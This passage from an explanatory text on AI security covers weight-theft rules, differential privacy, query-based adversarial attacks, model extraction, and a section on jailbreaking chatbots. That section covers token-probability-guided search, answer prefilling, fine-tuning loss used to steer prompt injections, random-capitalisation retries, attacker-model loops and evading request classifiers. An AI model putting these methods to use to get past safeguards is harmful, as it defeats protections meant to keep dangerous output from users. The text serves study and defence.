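California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer can comply with weak commitments, though the public can read them.

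Its reporting rule gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A developer may not have to report other weight thefts under this rule.

The European Union's AI Act goes further on paper by requiring providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if more than 10²⁵ operations were used in training it. The requirement has applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

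A voluntary code of practice explains what "adequate" means. Companies that sign it agree to keep a list of everywhere the weights are stored, encrypt the weights, restrict and log access to them, and screen staff who have access. They also agree to report a serious breach, including a theft of weights, within five days of learning of it, even if no one has been harmed.

Both sets of rules are meant to prevent catastrophic misuse of the largest language models. Face-recognition systems at borders, malware detectors and hospital pain classifiers fall far below the thresholds, although a thief could do more with their gradients than with a large language model's.

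### Protecting training data

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *AI Data Security* with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It lists ten practices for securing the data used to train and run AI systems. To keep data secret, it recommends classifying it by sensitivity, restricting access accordingly, encrypting it, and securely erasing storage devices before reusing them. To keep data intact, it recommends recording each dataset's origin and who has changed it (its provenance), and attaching digital signatures that reveal later changes.

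The second group of practices protects against poisoning but does nothing to stop a thief from copying the files. After a theft, the owner can still use provenance records to identify which models were trained on the stolen data.

The 2026 breaches suggest that owners should also keep track of what they share with suppliers. Notion had sent Fireworks its transcripts, and Cursor had given Fireworks a key with more access than it presumably needed. A company loses less in a supplier's breach if it sends only the records needed for a job and has the supplier delete them afterwards.

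Removing duplicates from training data is the easiest way to reduce leaks through the model. Lee and colleagues found in 2021 that one 61-word sentence occurred more than 60,000 times in a popular collection of web text. Models trained on a deduplicated version reproduced memorised text about ten times less often.

Differential privacy is the only method that comes with a proof. Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of models that might result,

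Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^η · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here η is the privacy budget and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. The privacy budget is usually written as ε, but it is unrelated to the perturbation budget. If η is small, training gives nearly the same range of models with or without any one person's record, so nobody can learn much about that record from the trained model.

To achieve this, developers compute the gradient of the loss separately for each example at each training step, shorten any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, sum the gradients, and add random noise in proportion to that fixed length. No single example can then push the weights further than the noise alone could.

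The definition limits how well membership inference can work. An attacker who wrongly labels a share F of non-members as members can correctly identify at most e^η · F + δ of the members. With F at 0.1% and η at 2, the limit is about 0.74%, compared with the 8.4% that Carlini and colleagues achieved on an unprotected CIFAR-10 model. With η at 8, a common value in research, e^η is almost 3,000 and the formula rules out practically nothing, although real attacks identify far fewer members than it permits.

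The noise reduces accuracy. De and colleagues reached 81.4% on CIFAR-10 in 2022 with η at 8 and no extra data, while ordinary training gives about 95%. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights that it trained from the start with η at 2. Google could not detect any memorised text in it, and judged it about as capable as ordinary models from five years earlier. The guarantee also covers only one record at a time, which for VaultGemma was a stretch of 1,024 tokens, so a secret that appears in many records gets less protection.

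Differential privacy does not help once training data has been stolen, because it only limits what someone can learn about the records from the model, and the thief already has the records. A thief with the sorted e-mails can train a surrogate spam filter on them without adding any noise. The owner's noise is also not designed to stop attacks from transferring from the surrogate to the owner's filter. It hides what is peculiar to single records but leaves the patterns that thousands of them share, and Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to those shared patterns.

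### After a leak

The owner of a leaked password or key can cancel it, but there is no equivalent for leaked weights or data. In May 2026 the makers of LiteLLM accidentally published an internal key and removed the file, but did not cancel the key. According to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026), an attacker used it in October to spread another doctored version of the tool, which users downloaded about 49,000 times in roughly two hours. On 4 November, Notion deleted everything it had stored with Fireworks, but two days later it heard that the intruders might already have customer data.

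Cancelling credentials still comes first, because the intruder may be using them to take more. Fireworks replaced the affected credentials. It also switched off some of the functions customers use to upload and download datasets, according to the Chinese journalist 杨 (2026) in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*. Takedown notices can make copies harder to find, as with LLaMA. A hidden mark in the weights can show whose copy leaked, and Mensch said the leaked Miqu file carried one.

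The owner of a leaked classifier can change the model that the thief is trying to fool. By replacing the leaked network with a retrained one, the owner might expect to regain something like the 14 points of accuracy that the defended network of Mądry and colleagues lost because attackers had its exact weights. Before replacing the network, the owner can run the same attacks on the leaked version as the thief will, and train the replacement on the results.

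Ge and colleagues' triggers showed that retraining on the same data helps much less if the data has leaked too. Collecting different data may not help much either if the model recognises common objects. A check that the thief has never seen, such as the second fingerprint Apple planned, is more promising, as is no longer relying on the model alone for the decision.

If a stolen language model knows something dangerous, replacing the version behind the portal doesn't help, because the thief can get the answers from the stolen copy. The owner can still warn the authorities and the people who would have to deal with the misuse. The stolen copy gives less of an advantage as open-weight models catch up. The European code of practice accounts for this by exempting a model from the security commitments once anyone can download a more capable one.

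## Finding a model's mistakes by querying its portal

An attacker who has neither the weights nor the training data can still send inputs to the model's portal and study the answers. Each answer shows how the model behaves near one input, and with enough answers the attacker can do without the gradient they would otherwise compute from the weights. The number of queries matters because each one takes time, often costs money and gives the owner a chance to notice the attack.

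In the made-up classifier with 1,000 inputs, the attacker's input scores 1.2, and they need to push the score below zero without knowing the weights. If the portal returns the score, the attacker can raise the first input value slightly and submit the result. The first weight is positive if the score goes up and negative if it goes down. After one query for the original input and one for each value, 1,001 in total, the attacker knows the sign of every weight. They can then lower the score by 1.5, as a thief with the weights could.

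### Estimating the gradient from scores

Against a neural network, an attack such as PGD needs fresh slopes at every step. The most direct way to measure them is to submit the picture twice for each value, once with the value slightly raised and once with it slightly lowered:

slope for value i ≈ [F(x + h·eᵢ) − F(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here F is the score that the portal returns, h is the small change, and eᵢ means that only value i changes. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so each step takes 301,056 queries. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) quotes a price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries for a commercial filter that detects indecent images. At that price, each step would cost about $720. An attacker with the weights can get the same slopes from one forward and one backward pass.

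Ilyas and colleagues cut the cost by changing all the values at once, at random. Their method, natural evolution strategies (NES), estimates the gradient as

ĝ = (1 / σn) · Σᵢ δᵢ · F(x + σδᵢ)

- δᵢ is a pattern of random noise, with one number for each value in the picture.
- σ scales the noise down so that it changes the picture only slightly.
- n is the number of noisy copies that the attacker submits, which was 50 per step in their tests.
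- F is the probability that the model gives to the class the attacker wants.

The noise patterns come in pairs with opposite signs, so the sum compares the effects of adding and subtracting each pattern and moves the estimate towards whichever gives the higher F. The attacker then takes an ordinary PGD step with ĝ in place of the true gradient.

Fifty answers are too few to estimate hundreds of thousands of slopes accurately. With m independent noise patterns and d input values, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(m/d). The network in the test took pictures with 268,203 values, and 50 copies contain 25 independent patterns, so the cosine is about 0.01. A step along the estimate therefore has roughly 1% of the effect of an equally long step along the true gradient. But the effect of a full-budget attack grows with the number of values, so in a large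 picture the attacker needs only a small part of that effect. The small gains also add up over many steps.

Ilyas and colleagues tried to make the network misclassify 1,000 ImageNet photographs as randomly chosen classes, while limiting the change to each image to ε = 0.05. They succeeded 99.2% of the time, with a median of 11,550 queries. Measuring the effect of each input value separately would have taken 536,406 queries for the first step alone.

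### Random search

An attacker can also try random changes without using the gradient. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) pick a random direction from a fixed set, add it to the picture or subtract it, and keep the change if the model's scores move toward a mistake. Their program is less than 20 lines long.

The Square Attack, which is also part of AutoAttack, makes bolder changes. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, describe it as follows:

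1. The attacker covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Each stripe raises or lowers each colour by the full budget ε.
2. The attacker picks a square at a random position and, for each of the three colours, shifts the whole square up or down by the full budget.
3. The attacker submits the picture. If the right class's lead over the best wrong class has shrunk, the square stays, and otherwise the attacker removes it.
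4. The attacker repeats this with smaller and smaller squares. The first ones cover 5% of the picture, or about 50 × 50 pixels in a photograph of 224 × 224.

Square changes work well against the networks in these tests because the first layer processes the picture in small square patches. A square change completely fills more of these patches than a scattered change of the same size. On ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network, the attack took an average of 401 queries when it changed scattered pixels independently and 73 when it used squares of uniform colour. The budget was again 0.05, but any wrong class counted as a success, so the task was much easier than the one Ilyas and colleagues attempted.

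The median attack on VGG-16, an older network, took one query, so the stripes alone fooled it on at least half of the pictures, before the attacker had learned anything about the model. As with the random noise that fooled commercial services, some of this success comes from altering the picture heavily rather than from knowing the target.

Random search also works on models whose gradients mislead attackers. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked the digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist small changes to every pixel, but limited the overall length of the change instead. At one such limit, the model classified 69.2% of the digits correctly after one run of PGD and 36.0% after 100 runs from different starting points. A single run of the Square Attack, with up to 10,000 queries, reduced its accuracy to 2.4%.

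*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) contrasts such results with cryptography, where a system that resists an attacker with inside knowledge also resists one without it. The owner of an AI model can't assume this after testing it only with attacks that use its gradients.

### When the portal returns only a label

Many portals return a label but no score. Ilyas and colleagues estimated the missing score by submitting 50 slightly noisy copies of a picture and counting how many received the label they wanted. The attack worked on 90% of the 100 pictures they tried, but took a median of 2.7 million queries. When they could see the top class and its score, they needed a median of 49,624. Using 50 labels to stand in for each score therefore required about 54 times as many queries.

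Labels are much more informative at the decision boundary, where the model switches from one answer to another. Suppose the classifier with 1,000 input values returns only "yes" or "no". At a point where the score is very close to zero, even a tiny change can flip the answer. An attacker who has one input that gets a "yes" and one that gets a "no" can find such a point in about a dozen queries by testing the midpoint between them, then the midpoint of the half that contains the switch, and so on. From there, one query for each input value reveals the sign of its weight, so hiding the score adds only about a dozen queries to the attack.

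The same approach works on pictures. To make a photograph of a dog pass as a car, the attacker starts with a photograph of a car and blends it step by step into the dog:

x(α) = (1 − α) · dog + α · car

At α = 1 the model's answer is "car", and at α = 0 it is "dog". Each query halves the range in which the answer switches, so ten queries narrow it to 1/1,024 of the distance between the pictures. The blend at that point may still look like two photographs on top of each other. The attacker now has to search along the boundary between the two answers for an image much closer to the dog picture.

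*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the first general method for doing this, the Boundary Attack. The attacker takes a small random step that brings the altered picture closer to the original, keeps the step if the model still gives the wrong answer, and otherwise discards it and tries another. The method is simple and eventually finds changes about as small as gradient attacks do, but it doesn't use the discarded steps to choose better ones.

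HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, developed from the same idea, uses them all. At a point x on the boundary, the attacker submits B slightly different pictures, each shifted by a small distance δ in a random direction u_b, and computes

v = (1/B) · Σ_b φ(x + δ·u_b) · u_b

where φ is 1 if the altered picture fools the model and −1 if it doesn't. Near the boundary roughly half of the pictures fall on either side. Adding the directions that worked and subtracting those that failed cancels most of the randomness, and leaves a direction that points across the boundary into the region of wrong answers. Chen and colleagues proved that, on average, this direction approaches the true gradient as δ shrinks. It works only at the boundary, because elsewhere nearly all the answers would be the same.

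The attacker moves the picture along v, halving the step if the model gives the right answer again. They then bisect back towards the original until they reach a closer point on the boundary, and repeat the process. The first round uses 100 random directions, and later rounds use more because the estimate has to be more accurate as the picture gets closer to the original.

Chen and colleagues tested their HopSkipJump attack on ImageNet and measured the largest change to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. When any wrong class counted as success, the median change was 0.057 after 1,000 queries, 0.017 after 5,000 and 0.007 after 20,000. The usual limit for ImageNet is 4/255, or about 0.016, so 5,000 queries were nearly enough for half the pictures. The Boundary Attack's median was still 0.234 after 5,000 queries. When HopSkipJump had to produce a particular wrong class, its median was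 still 0.091 after 20,000 queries.

None of these ideas was entirely new. *SurFree* (Maho, 2021) reports that researchers had been using bisection and estimates of the boundary's direction since 1997 to remove digital watermarks, the hidden marks that identify a picture's owner. The watermark detectors also gave only yes-or-no answers, and one of the later removal methods closely resembled HopSkipJump.

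### The best attacks of 2026

Later attacks simplify the search to use fewer queries. The most damaging changes usually move nearly every pixel value by the maximum amount allowed, so the attacker only has to choose plus or minus for each value. RayS starts with all pluses, flips the signs in one block at a time, and keeps a flip if it brings the boundary closer. But it has to bisect again to measure each improvement. *ADBA* (2024) avoids most of this bisection by trying two patterns at the same distance. If only one fools the model, that one is better, and the attacker doesn't need to know exactly where the boundary lies.

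*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DPAttack, which uses a better starting pattern. DPAttack computes which coarse and fine patterns are strong in the original picture and generates noise with a similar mix. This takes no queries. On average, changing each value by 0.078 in the direction of this noise was enough to cross the boundary, compared with 0.363 for ordinary random noise and 0.518 for the all-plus pattern. DPAttack then flips whole connected patches of the noise instead of cutting the picture into equal blocks.

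The table lists results for ImageNet models without defences.

| Attack | Portal returns | Aim | ε | Success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 | All scores | Targeted | 0.05 | 99.2% | Median 11,550 |
| NES, Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 | Label | Targeted | 0.05 | 90% | Median 2.7 million |
| Square Attack, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2019 | All scores | Untargeted | 0.05 | 100% | Average 73 |
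| HopSkipJump, Chen and colleagues, 2019 | Label | Untargeted | 0.057 | 50% | 1,000 |
| DPAttack, Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Label | Untargeted | 0.05 | 55% | At most 50 |
| DPAttack, Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Label | Untargeted | 0.05 | 97.5% | At most 1,000 |

Liu and colleagues' attack reached a 100% success rate within 3,000 queries, using 180 on average. On the same type of network, the Square Attack needed 73 with full access to the scores. So if an attacker will accept any wrong answer, hiding the scores now makes the attack take two to three times as many queries, at least against undefended models.

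Comparisons between rival methods are less reliable than the individual results. In Liu and colleagues' tests, HopSkipJump succeeded on only about 21% of the pictures with 5,000 queries. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the same number of queries was enough to fool the model on more than half of the pictures, with changes well within the size limit Liu's group used. The two groups must have set up HopSkipJump differently, so DPAttack's lead over it is probably exaggerated. DPAttack's lead over ADBA was large with 50 queries (55% against 22.5%) but small with 500 (92% against 87.5%).

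Targeted attacks with labels alone remain hard because a random pattern of changes may well lead to some wrong class, but seldom to the one the attacker wants. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts with a picture of the wanted class. It marks each pixel value with a plus where that picture is brighter than the original and a minus where it is darker, then uses these signs as its pattern of changes. On ImageNet, such a pattern reached the wanted class 10% of the time when the changes were large enough, compared with 0.5% for patterns from unrelated pictures. If the pattern fails, GuidedRay rotates, crops or recolours the example picture and tries again, using one query per attempt.

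GuidedRay succeeded 81% of the time on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03 and 40% on ImageNet at ε = 0.2, using 5,000 queries and one example picture. The ImageNet limit on changes to the picture is nearly 13 times the usual one, so the changes would be plain to see. Success on ImageNet rose to 77% with 30 example pictures. An attacker who also has leaked training data would have plenty of such examples, though anyone can find pictures of common objects.

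Adversarial training also protects against these attacks, because it leaves fewer mistakes to find. GuidedRay's success rate on CIFAR-10 dropped from 81% to 5.7% when the target model had been adversarially trained. DPAttack, which accepts any wrong class, fooled a defended CIFAR-10 model on 22.5% of pictures and a defended ImageNet model on 50.5%, both within 1,000 queries.

### Attacks on live services

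Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a service that labels the contents of pictures. They took a photograph of skiers and made the service label it "dog", with 91% confidence. Google's service was harder to attack than a laboratory model for several reasons:

- It could choose among thousands of labels, and no complete list of them was available.
- It returned confidence scores that did not add up to one and did not seem to be probabilities.
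- It listed only some of the labels for each picture, and the length of the list varied. For the skiers, "dog" was not on it, so the attackers had no score to improve.

To solve the last problem, the researchers started from a photograph of a dog, which did have "dog" on its list of labels, and gradually changed it to look like the skiers while keeping that label on the list. The final picture differed from the original photograph of the skiers by up to 0.1 per pixel value, twice the limit in their laboratory tests. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that this picture took about 20,000 queries.

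Images used in laboratory research don't always suit such services either. Mao and colleagues submitted a handwritten zero to Amazon's service, which returned "text", "number" and "symbol" but not "zero", so an attack on digits would have had no correct answer to change.

Recent attacks need far fewer queries. With a budget of 0.05 and an average of about 20 queries, Liu and colleagues fooled the image-labelling services of Google and Imagga on every picture they tried, Baidu's on 90% and Tencent's on 75%. An attacker who also has surrogates can succeed with even fewer. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) used 20 public models to prepare its pictures and Google's answers to improve them. It reports a 91% success rate on 100 pictures, with an average of 2.9 queries and a budget of 12/255.

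Part of the drop from 20,000 queries to 20 or fewer comes from an easier goal. The earlier attack had to get a picture of skiers labeled as a dog, while in the later tests any change of the top label was enough. Such a change is easier to achieve when a service gives several correct labels to one picture, since one correct label may replace another. To get a banned picture past a filter, an attacker would have to remove every label that the filter looks for.

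Even so, attacks have become far cheaper and faster. At $2.40 per 1,000 queries, the 2.7 million queries of the 2018 label-only attack would cost about $6,500. They would take 25 hours at the 1,800 requests a minute that Google allowed in 2019. At the same rates, 20 queries cost about five cents and take less than a second.

### What else a portal reveals

Owners sometimes publish a model's scores by accident. In 2019 two security researchers, Will Pearce and Nick Landers, found that Proofpoint's e-mail filter wrote its scores into the headers of the messages it handled. They could use these scores to build a copy of the filter and learn which words made a message look harmless, as the sender of the advertisement learned about "meeting".

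Explanations can reveal more than scores. If the spam filter explained a decision with "free: +4, exclamation mark: +1", the sender of the advertisement would learn two of its four weights from one query. Some image services return a heat map of the areas that mattered most to a decision. If the map showed the exact slope for every value, the attacker wouldn't need the 301,056 queries of the one-at-a-time method. Most maps are coarser and don't show whether a value should go up or down, but they show the attacker which areas to focus on.

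Error messages can help an attacker choose a surrogate. Most ImageNet networks take pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, so an error message that gives the required size as 299 × 299 suggests a network from the Inception family, which includes the one that Ilyas and colleagues attacked. Error messages can also help against chatbots, which often have a separate filter in front of the model. If the filter's error message looks different from the model's own refusals, an attacker can tell which of the two blocked a request and try to get past that one.

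The most useful output a language model can give an attacker is the probability of each token. If a chatbot returns only refusals, the attacker can't tell whether any attempt came close. With token probabilities, they can see, for example, that one wording raised the chance of a compliant first word from one in a million to one in ten thousand, and build on that wording. In 2024 Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, three of the four inventors of the Square Attack, used token probabilities to guide a random search against chatbots. They combined the search with a hand-written prompt and got compliant answers to all 50 of their test requests from several models, including GPT-3.5.

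Anthropic's Claude models did not return token probabilities, so the same researchers used a feature that let developers write the beginning of the model's answer. They again succeeded on every request. These models are old now, but the case shows that removing one feature may not help much if another is just as useful to an attacker.

In 2025, Labunets and colleagues found a less obvious source of scores. Google let customers fine-tune its Gemini models on their own examples and reported the training loss, which is low when the model already assigns a high probability to the example's answer. If the training hardly changes the model, the reported loss is in effect a score for the original model. The researchers used it to guide a search for effective prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI assistant reads. Their success rate was 65% to 82%, depending on the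 version of Gemini. Google could not stop reporting the loss without hurting honest customers, who need it to see whether their training is working.

### Trial and error with language models

Attackers can also break a chatbot's safeguards using only its written answers. A refusal doesn't show which changes to a request would bring it closer to succeeding. But the attacker can word the request in any way that gets a useful answer, whereas a disguised picture has to stay within ε of the original. The developer trained the model to refuse using a limited set of examples, and there are always wordings unlike any of them.

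Chatbots also usually pick their words partly at random, so an attempt that fails once may succeed later. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues used this in a program that randomly changed the spelling and capitalisation of a request and submitted up to 10,000 versions. It got a forbidden answer for 89% of the test requests to GPT-4o and 78% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even if each version has only one chance in 2,000 of working, at least one of 10,000 will almost certainly work. The success rate rose so regularly with the number of attempts that the researchers could predict the results of long runs from shorter ones.

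An attacker can get by with fewer queries by reading the model's answers. A refusal often indicates what in the request triggered it, and a vague or partial answer shows that the attempt was close. In 2023 Chao and colleagues automated this process with a second language model, which wrote a request, received the target's answer and a rating of how close it came to the forbidden one, and then wrote an improved request. It often succeeded within 20 queries, far fewer than the gradient method GCG needs. The attacking model makes large, meaningful changes, such as a new pretext for the request, which a search that replaces one token at a time would be unlikely to find.

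Nasr and colleagues showed with their adaptive search that the same loop works against defences. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that automated probing can also get past the separate classifiers that screen requests to leading chatbots.

Such an attacker still has to make the failed attempts on the owner's system. Hughes and colleagues' 10,000 versions of one request would look unusual in any owner's logs, while 20 differently worded requests might not.

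## Copying a model through its portal

The 1,001 queries that reveal the sign of every weight in the made-up classifier can also reveal the weights themselves. The attacker then has a working copy of the classifier and can use it to prepare attacks without sending another query. Model extraction is much harder with larger models, so attackers often copy only part of the model or build their own model that behaves like it.

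### Solving for the weights

Portals usually return a probability instead of the raw score. For a classifier that adds up weighted inputs, the usual conversion is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

where x is the list of input values, w the list of weights and b the offset, a constant like the −3 in the spam filter. The attacker can reverse the conversion:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w · x + b

The attacker chose x, and the portal returned p, so each answer gives one linear equation with 1,001 unknowns (the 1,000 weights and the offset). With 1,001 answers, the attacker can solve for all the unknowns, as long as none of the equations follows from the others.

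For example, the input that scores 1.2 gets a probability of 0.76852. If the attacker raises the input's first value by 0.1, the probability becomes 0.76941. These probabilities convert back to scores of 1.200 and 1.205, so the first weight is 0.005 / 0.1 = 0.05. This calculation needs precise probabilities, because a portal that rounded to two decimals would have returned 0.77 both times.

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed that the method worked on the commercial machine-learning services of the time. They attacked models they had trained themselves. To copy a two-class classifier of this kind, they needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies gave the same answers as the originals on every input they tested. At Google's minimum price of 50 cents per 1,000 queries, each copy cost less than ten cents. The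 number of queries depends only on the number of weights, so training a model on more records doesn't make it cost more to copy.

They also copied decision trees, which have no weights to solve for. A tree applies a series of tests to the input, such as whether a person's income is above a certain amount, and ends at one of many leaves, each with its own label and confidence value. The attacker changes one input value at a time and watches for the confidence to change, which means the input has reached a different leaf. The attacker recovers the tests by finding the exact values at which this happens. Copying one tree took 4,013 queries.

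Without the probabilities, Tramèr and colleagues could still make copies that matched the originals on more than 99% of inputs, but this took up to 100 times as many queries.

A copy can also reduce the number of portal queries that other attacks need. One attack reconstructs people's faces from a face-recognition model by searching for the picture that the model most confidently identifies as a given person. Running this search through the portal for all 40 people that a test model could recognize would have taken about 800,000 queries. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to copy the model, then ran all 40 searches on the copy. The faces looked the same as those from the original model.

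### Recovering deep networks

Once a network has a hidden layer, the equations are no longer linear, because the weights of one layer multiply those of the next. Tramèr and colleagues therefore copied a small network by training a second one on its answers. The original had 2,225 weights. The copy agreed with it on 98.2% of test inputs after 1,112 queries and on 99.96% after 11,125. At five queries per weight, a model with a billion weights would take five billion queries. Training may also produce weights that fit the answers only roughly.

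Since 2020, cryptographers have tried to recover the actual weights of deeper networks with methods that resemble attacks on ciphers. They usually target networks that use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each neuron, a unit in a layer, is therefore either on or off. The network is linear as long as no neuron switches, so an attacker who moves the input along a straight line sees the output change at a steady rate until a neuron switches and the rate suddenly changes.

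Suppose a neuron computes max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 4) and the next layer multiplies the result by 3. The slopes on the two sides of the switching point differ by 6 for x₁ and by −3 for x₂, so the attacker learns that the neuron's weights are in the ratio 2 to −1. But the attacker can't yet tell on which side the neuron is active. A neuron that computes max(0, 4 − 2x₁ + x₂) switches at the same points and causes the same jump. A layer with n neurons has 2ⁿ possible combinations, and the early attacks tried them all. Once the attacker has worked out a layer, they can calculate its output and start on the next.

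In 2020 Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovered a digit classifier with 100,000 weights in this way, using about three million queries and less than an hour of computing. Depth was the main obstacle. According to *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025), later reports of success on deeper networks assumed that the attacker already had part of the answer, and in practice the attacks stalled after the third layer. Neurons that are off hide the weights behind them, which leaves the attacker with too few equations. The attacker can also mistake a neuron switching on or off in a deeper layer for one in the layer under attack.

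Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues corrected for both problems and recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight layers of only eight neurons each. The copies were nearly exact on 73% of the input space. The attacker has to know the architecture, be able to submit any numbers as input, and receive the raw output with 64-bit precision.

If the portal returns only labels, the attacker can't measure slopes but can follow the decision boundary, which bends wherever it meets a neuron's switching point. The first such attack handled networks with at most four neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) introduced an attack whose running time no longer grows exponentially with the size of the network. But a neuron that is always on never causes a bend, and *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*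 (2025) found that a single such neuron can block the attack. In deeper networks, it also becomes exponentially harder to observe a rarely switching neuron switch. The 2025 paper proposes recovering the missing weights from the next layer instead.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, carried out the whole attack on trained networks using only labels. The networks classified digits or clothing, and each had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons and about 14,000 weights. When tested on random noise rather than pictures, the copies gave the same label as the originals for at least 98% of inputs.

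The attack took about 5 billion queries for the networks with four hidden layers and 106 billion for those with six. At the rates quoted earlier for commercial image services, $2.40 per 1,000 queries and 1,800 queries a minute, copying the smaller networks would cost about $13 million and take more than five years, while copying the larger ones would cost about $250 million and take over a century. Exact recovery through a portal that returns only labels is therefore possible but prohibitively expensive, even for tiny networks.

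Production language models pose further problems. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, listed five reasons why the existing methods failed on them:

- Users submit tokens, so an attacker can't change the input in tiny steps.
- The models use functions other than ReLU.
- They contain components that the methods could not handle, such as attention, which lets a model combine information from different parts of a text.
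- They are vastly larger than any network that researchers had recovered.
- Their portals return numbers with limited precision.

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) have since overcome the second, third and fifth of these in the laboratory. Language models are built from many stacked transformer blocks, each of which includes attention. Zheng and colleagues recovered blocks with up to about a million weights. When the block used a low-precision number format common in AI, the copy's outputs differed from the original's by less than 1%. The attack needed less than one query for every two weights, because each answer contained 256 numbers.

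But they attacked a single artificial block, choosing the numbers that went into it and seeing the numbers that came out. A chatbot's user can't do either, because the tokens they type pass through every block in turn before any output appears.

### The last layer of a production language model

Carlini and colleagues found that they could steal one layer of a production model without touching the rest. A language model's earlier layers turn the text into a list of h numbers, called the hidden state. The last layer turns this into one raw score, or logit, for each of the l tokens that the model knows:

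z = W · g

Here g is the hidden state, z the list of logits, and W a table of weights with l rows and h columns. The number of tokens is usually much larger than the hidden size. One version of LLaMA, for example, has 32,000 tokens and a hidden size of 8,192.

Every possible answer is therefore a mixture of only h columns. For example, a tiny model with five tokens and a hidden size of two might have a last layer with the columns (1, 0, 2, 1, −1) and (0, 1, 1, −1, 3). If the hidden state is (2, 1), the logits are (2, 1, 5, 1, 1). If it is (1, 3), they are (1, 3, 5, −2, 8). Any further answer must be a combination of these two. The hidden state (3, 4), for instance, gives their sum, (3, 4, 10, −1, 9). An attacker who sees only the logits can find the hidden size by submitting prompts until every new answer is a combination of earlier ones, then counting the independent answers.

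Real answers contain rounding errors, so no answer is an exact combination of others. The attacker puts all the answers into one large table and uses a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to measure how much they vary in each independent direction. The variation drops sharply after the real directions, where only rounding errors remain. On Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model with a hidden size of 2,048, the drop came after 2,047 directions. On the smallest GPT-2, the method gave 757 instead of the official 768, because the model used only 757 dimensions.

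The same calculation gives the last layer, except that its columns may be mixed together in an unknown way. In the tiny model, the attacker knows which answers are possible but can't tell whether the columns are the two above or two mixtures of them. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes how to rule out most of the possible mixtures using the shape that the logits form. Many models scale their hidden states to the same length just before the last layer, so the logits lie on a stretched sphere.

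No production portal returned all the logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, but it also let users add a bias to the logit of any token, for example to make a model avoid a word. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside the token R that was already the likeliest. If y is a returned log-probability, then

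zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

so each query gave the logits of four tokens relative to R. With OpenAI's permission, they tried the attack on several of its models.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding it | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | About $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | About $8,000 (estimate) |

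OpenAI confirmed that all the sizes were right and asked the researchers not to publish those for the GPT-3.5 models. Finlayson and colleagues, who independently found the same weakness, estimated the size for gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096.

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Among other changes, Carlini and colleagues suggested stopping users from combining the bias with log-probabilities in one query, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. The attack is still possible, because an attacker can raise a token's bias until it becomes the model's first choice, then work out the logit from the bias needed.

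The stolen layer is of little direct use for fooling the model. It would make up about 0.4% of the weights in the largest LLaMA, and an attacker can't calculate how the loss changes with the input without the layers between it and the input. Carlini and colleagues saw "no immediate practical consequences" and no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer. Still, an attacker could compare the stolen layer with those of public models to check whether the target is a fine-tuned version of one. If it is, the attacker can download most of the rest of the model.

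### Copying behaviour

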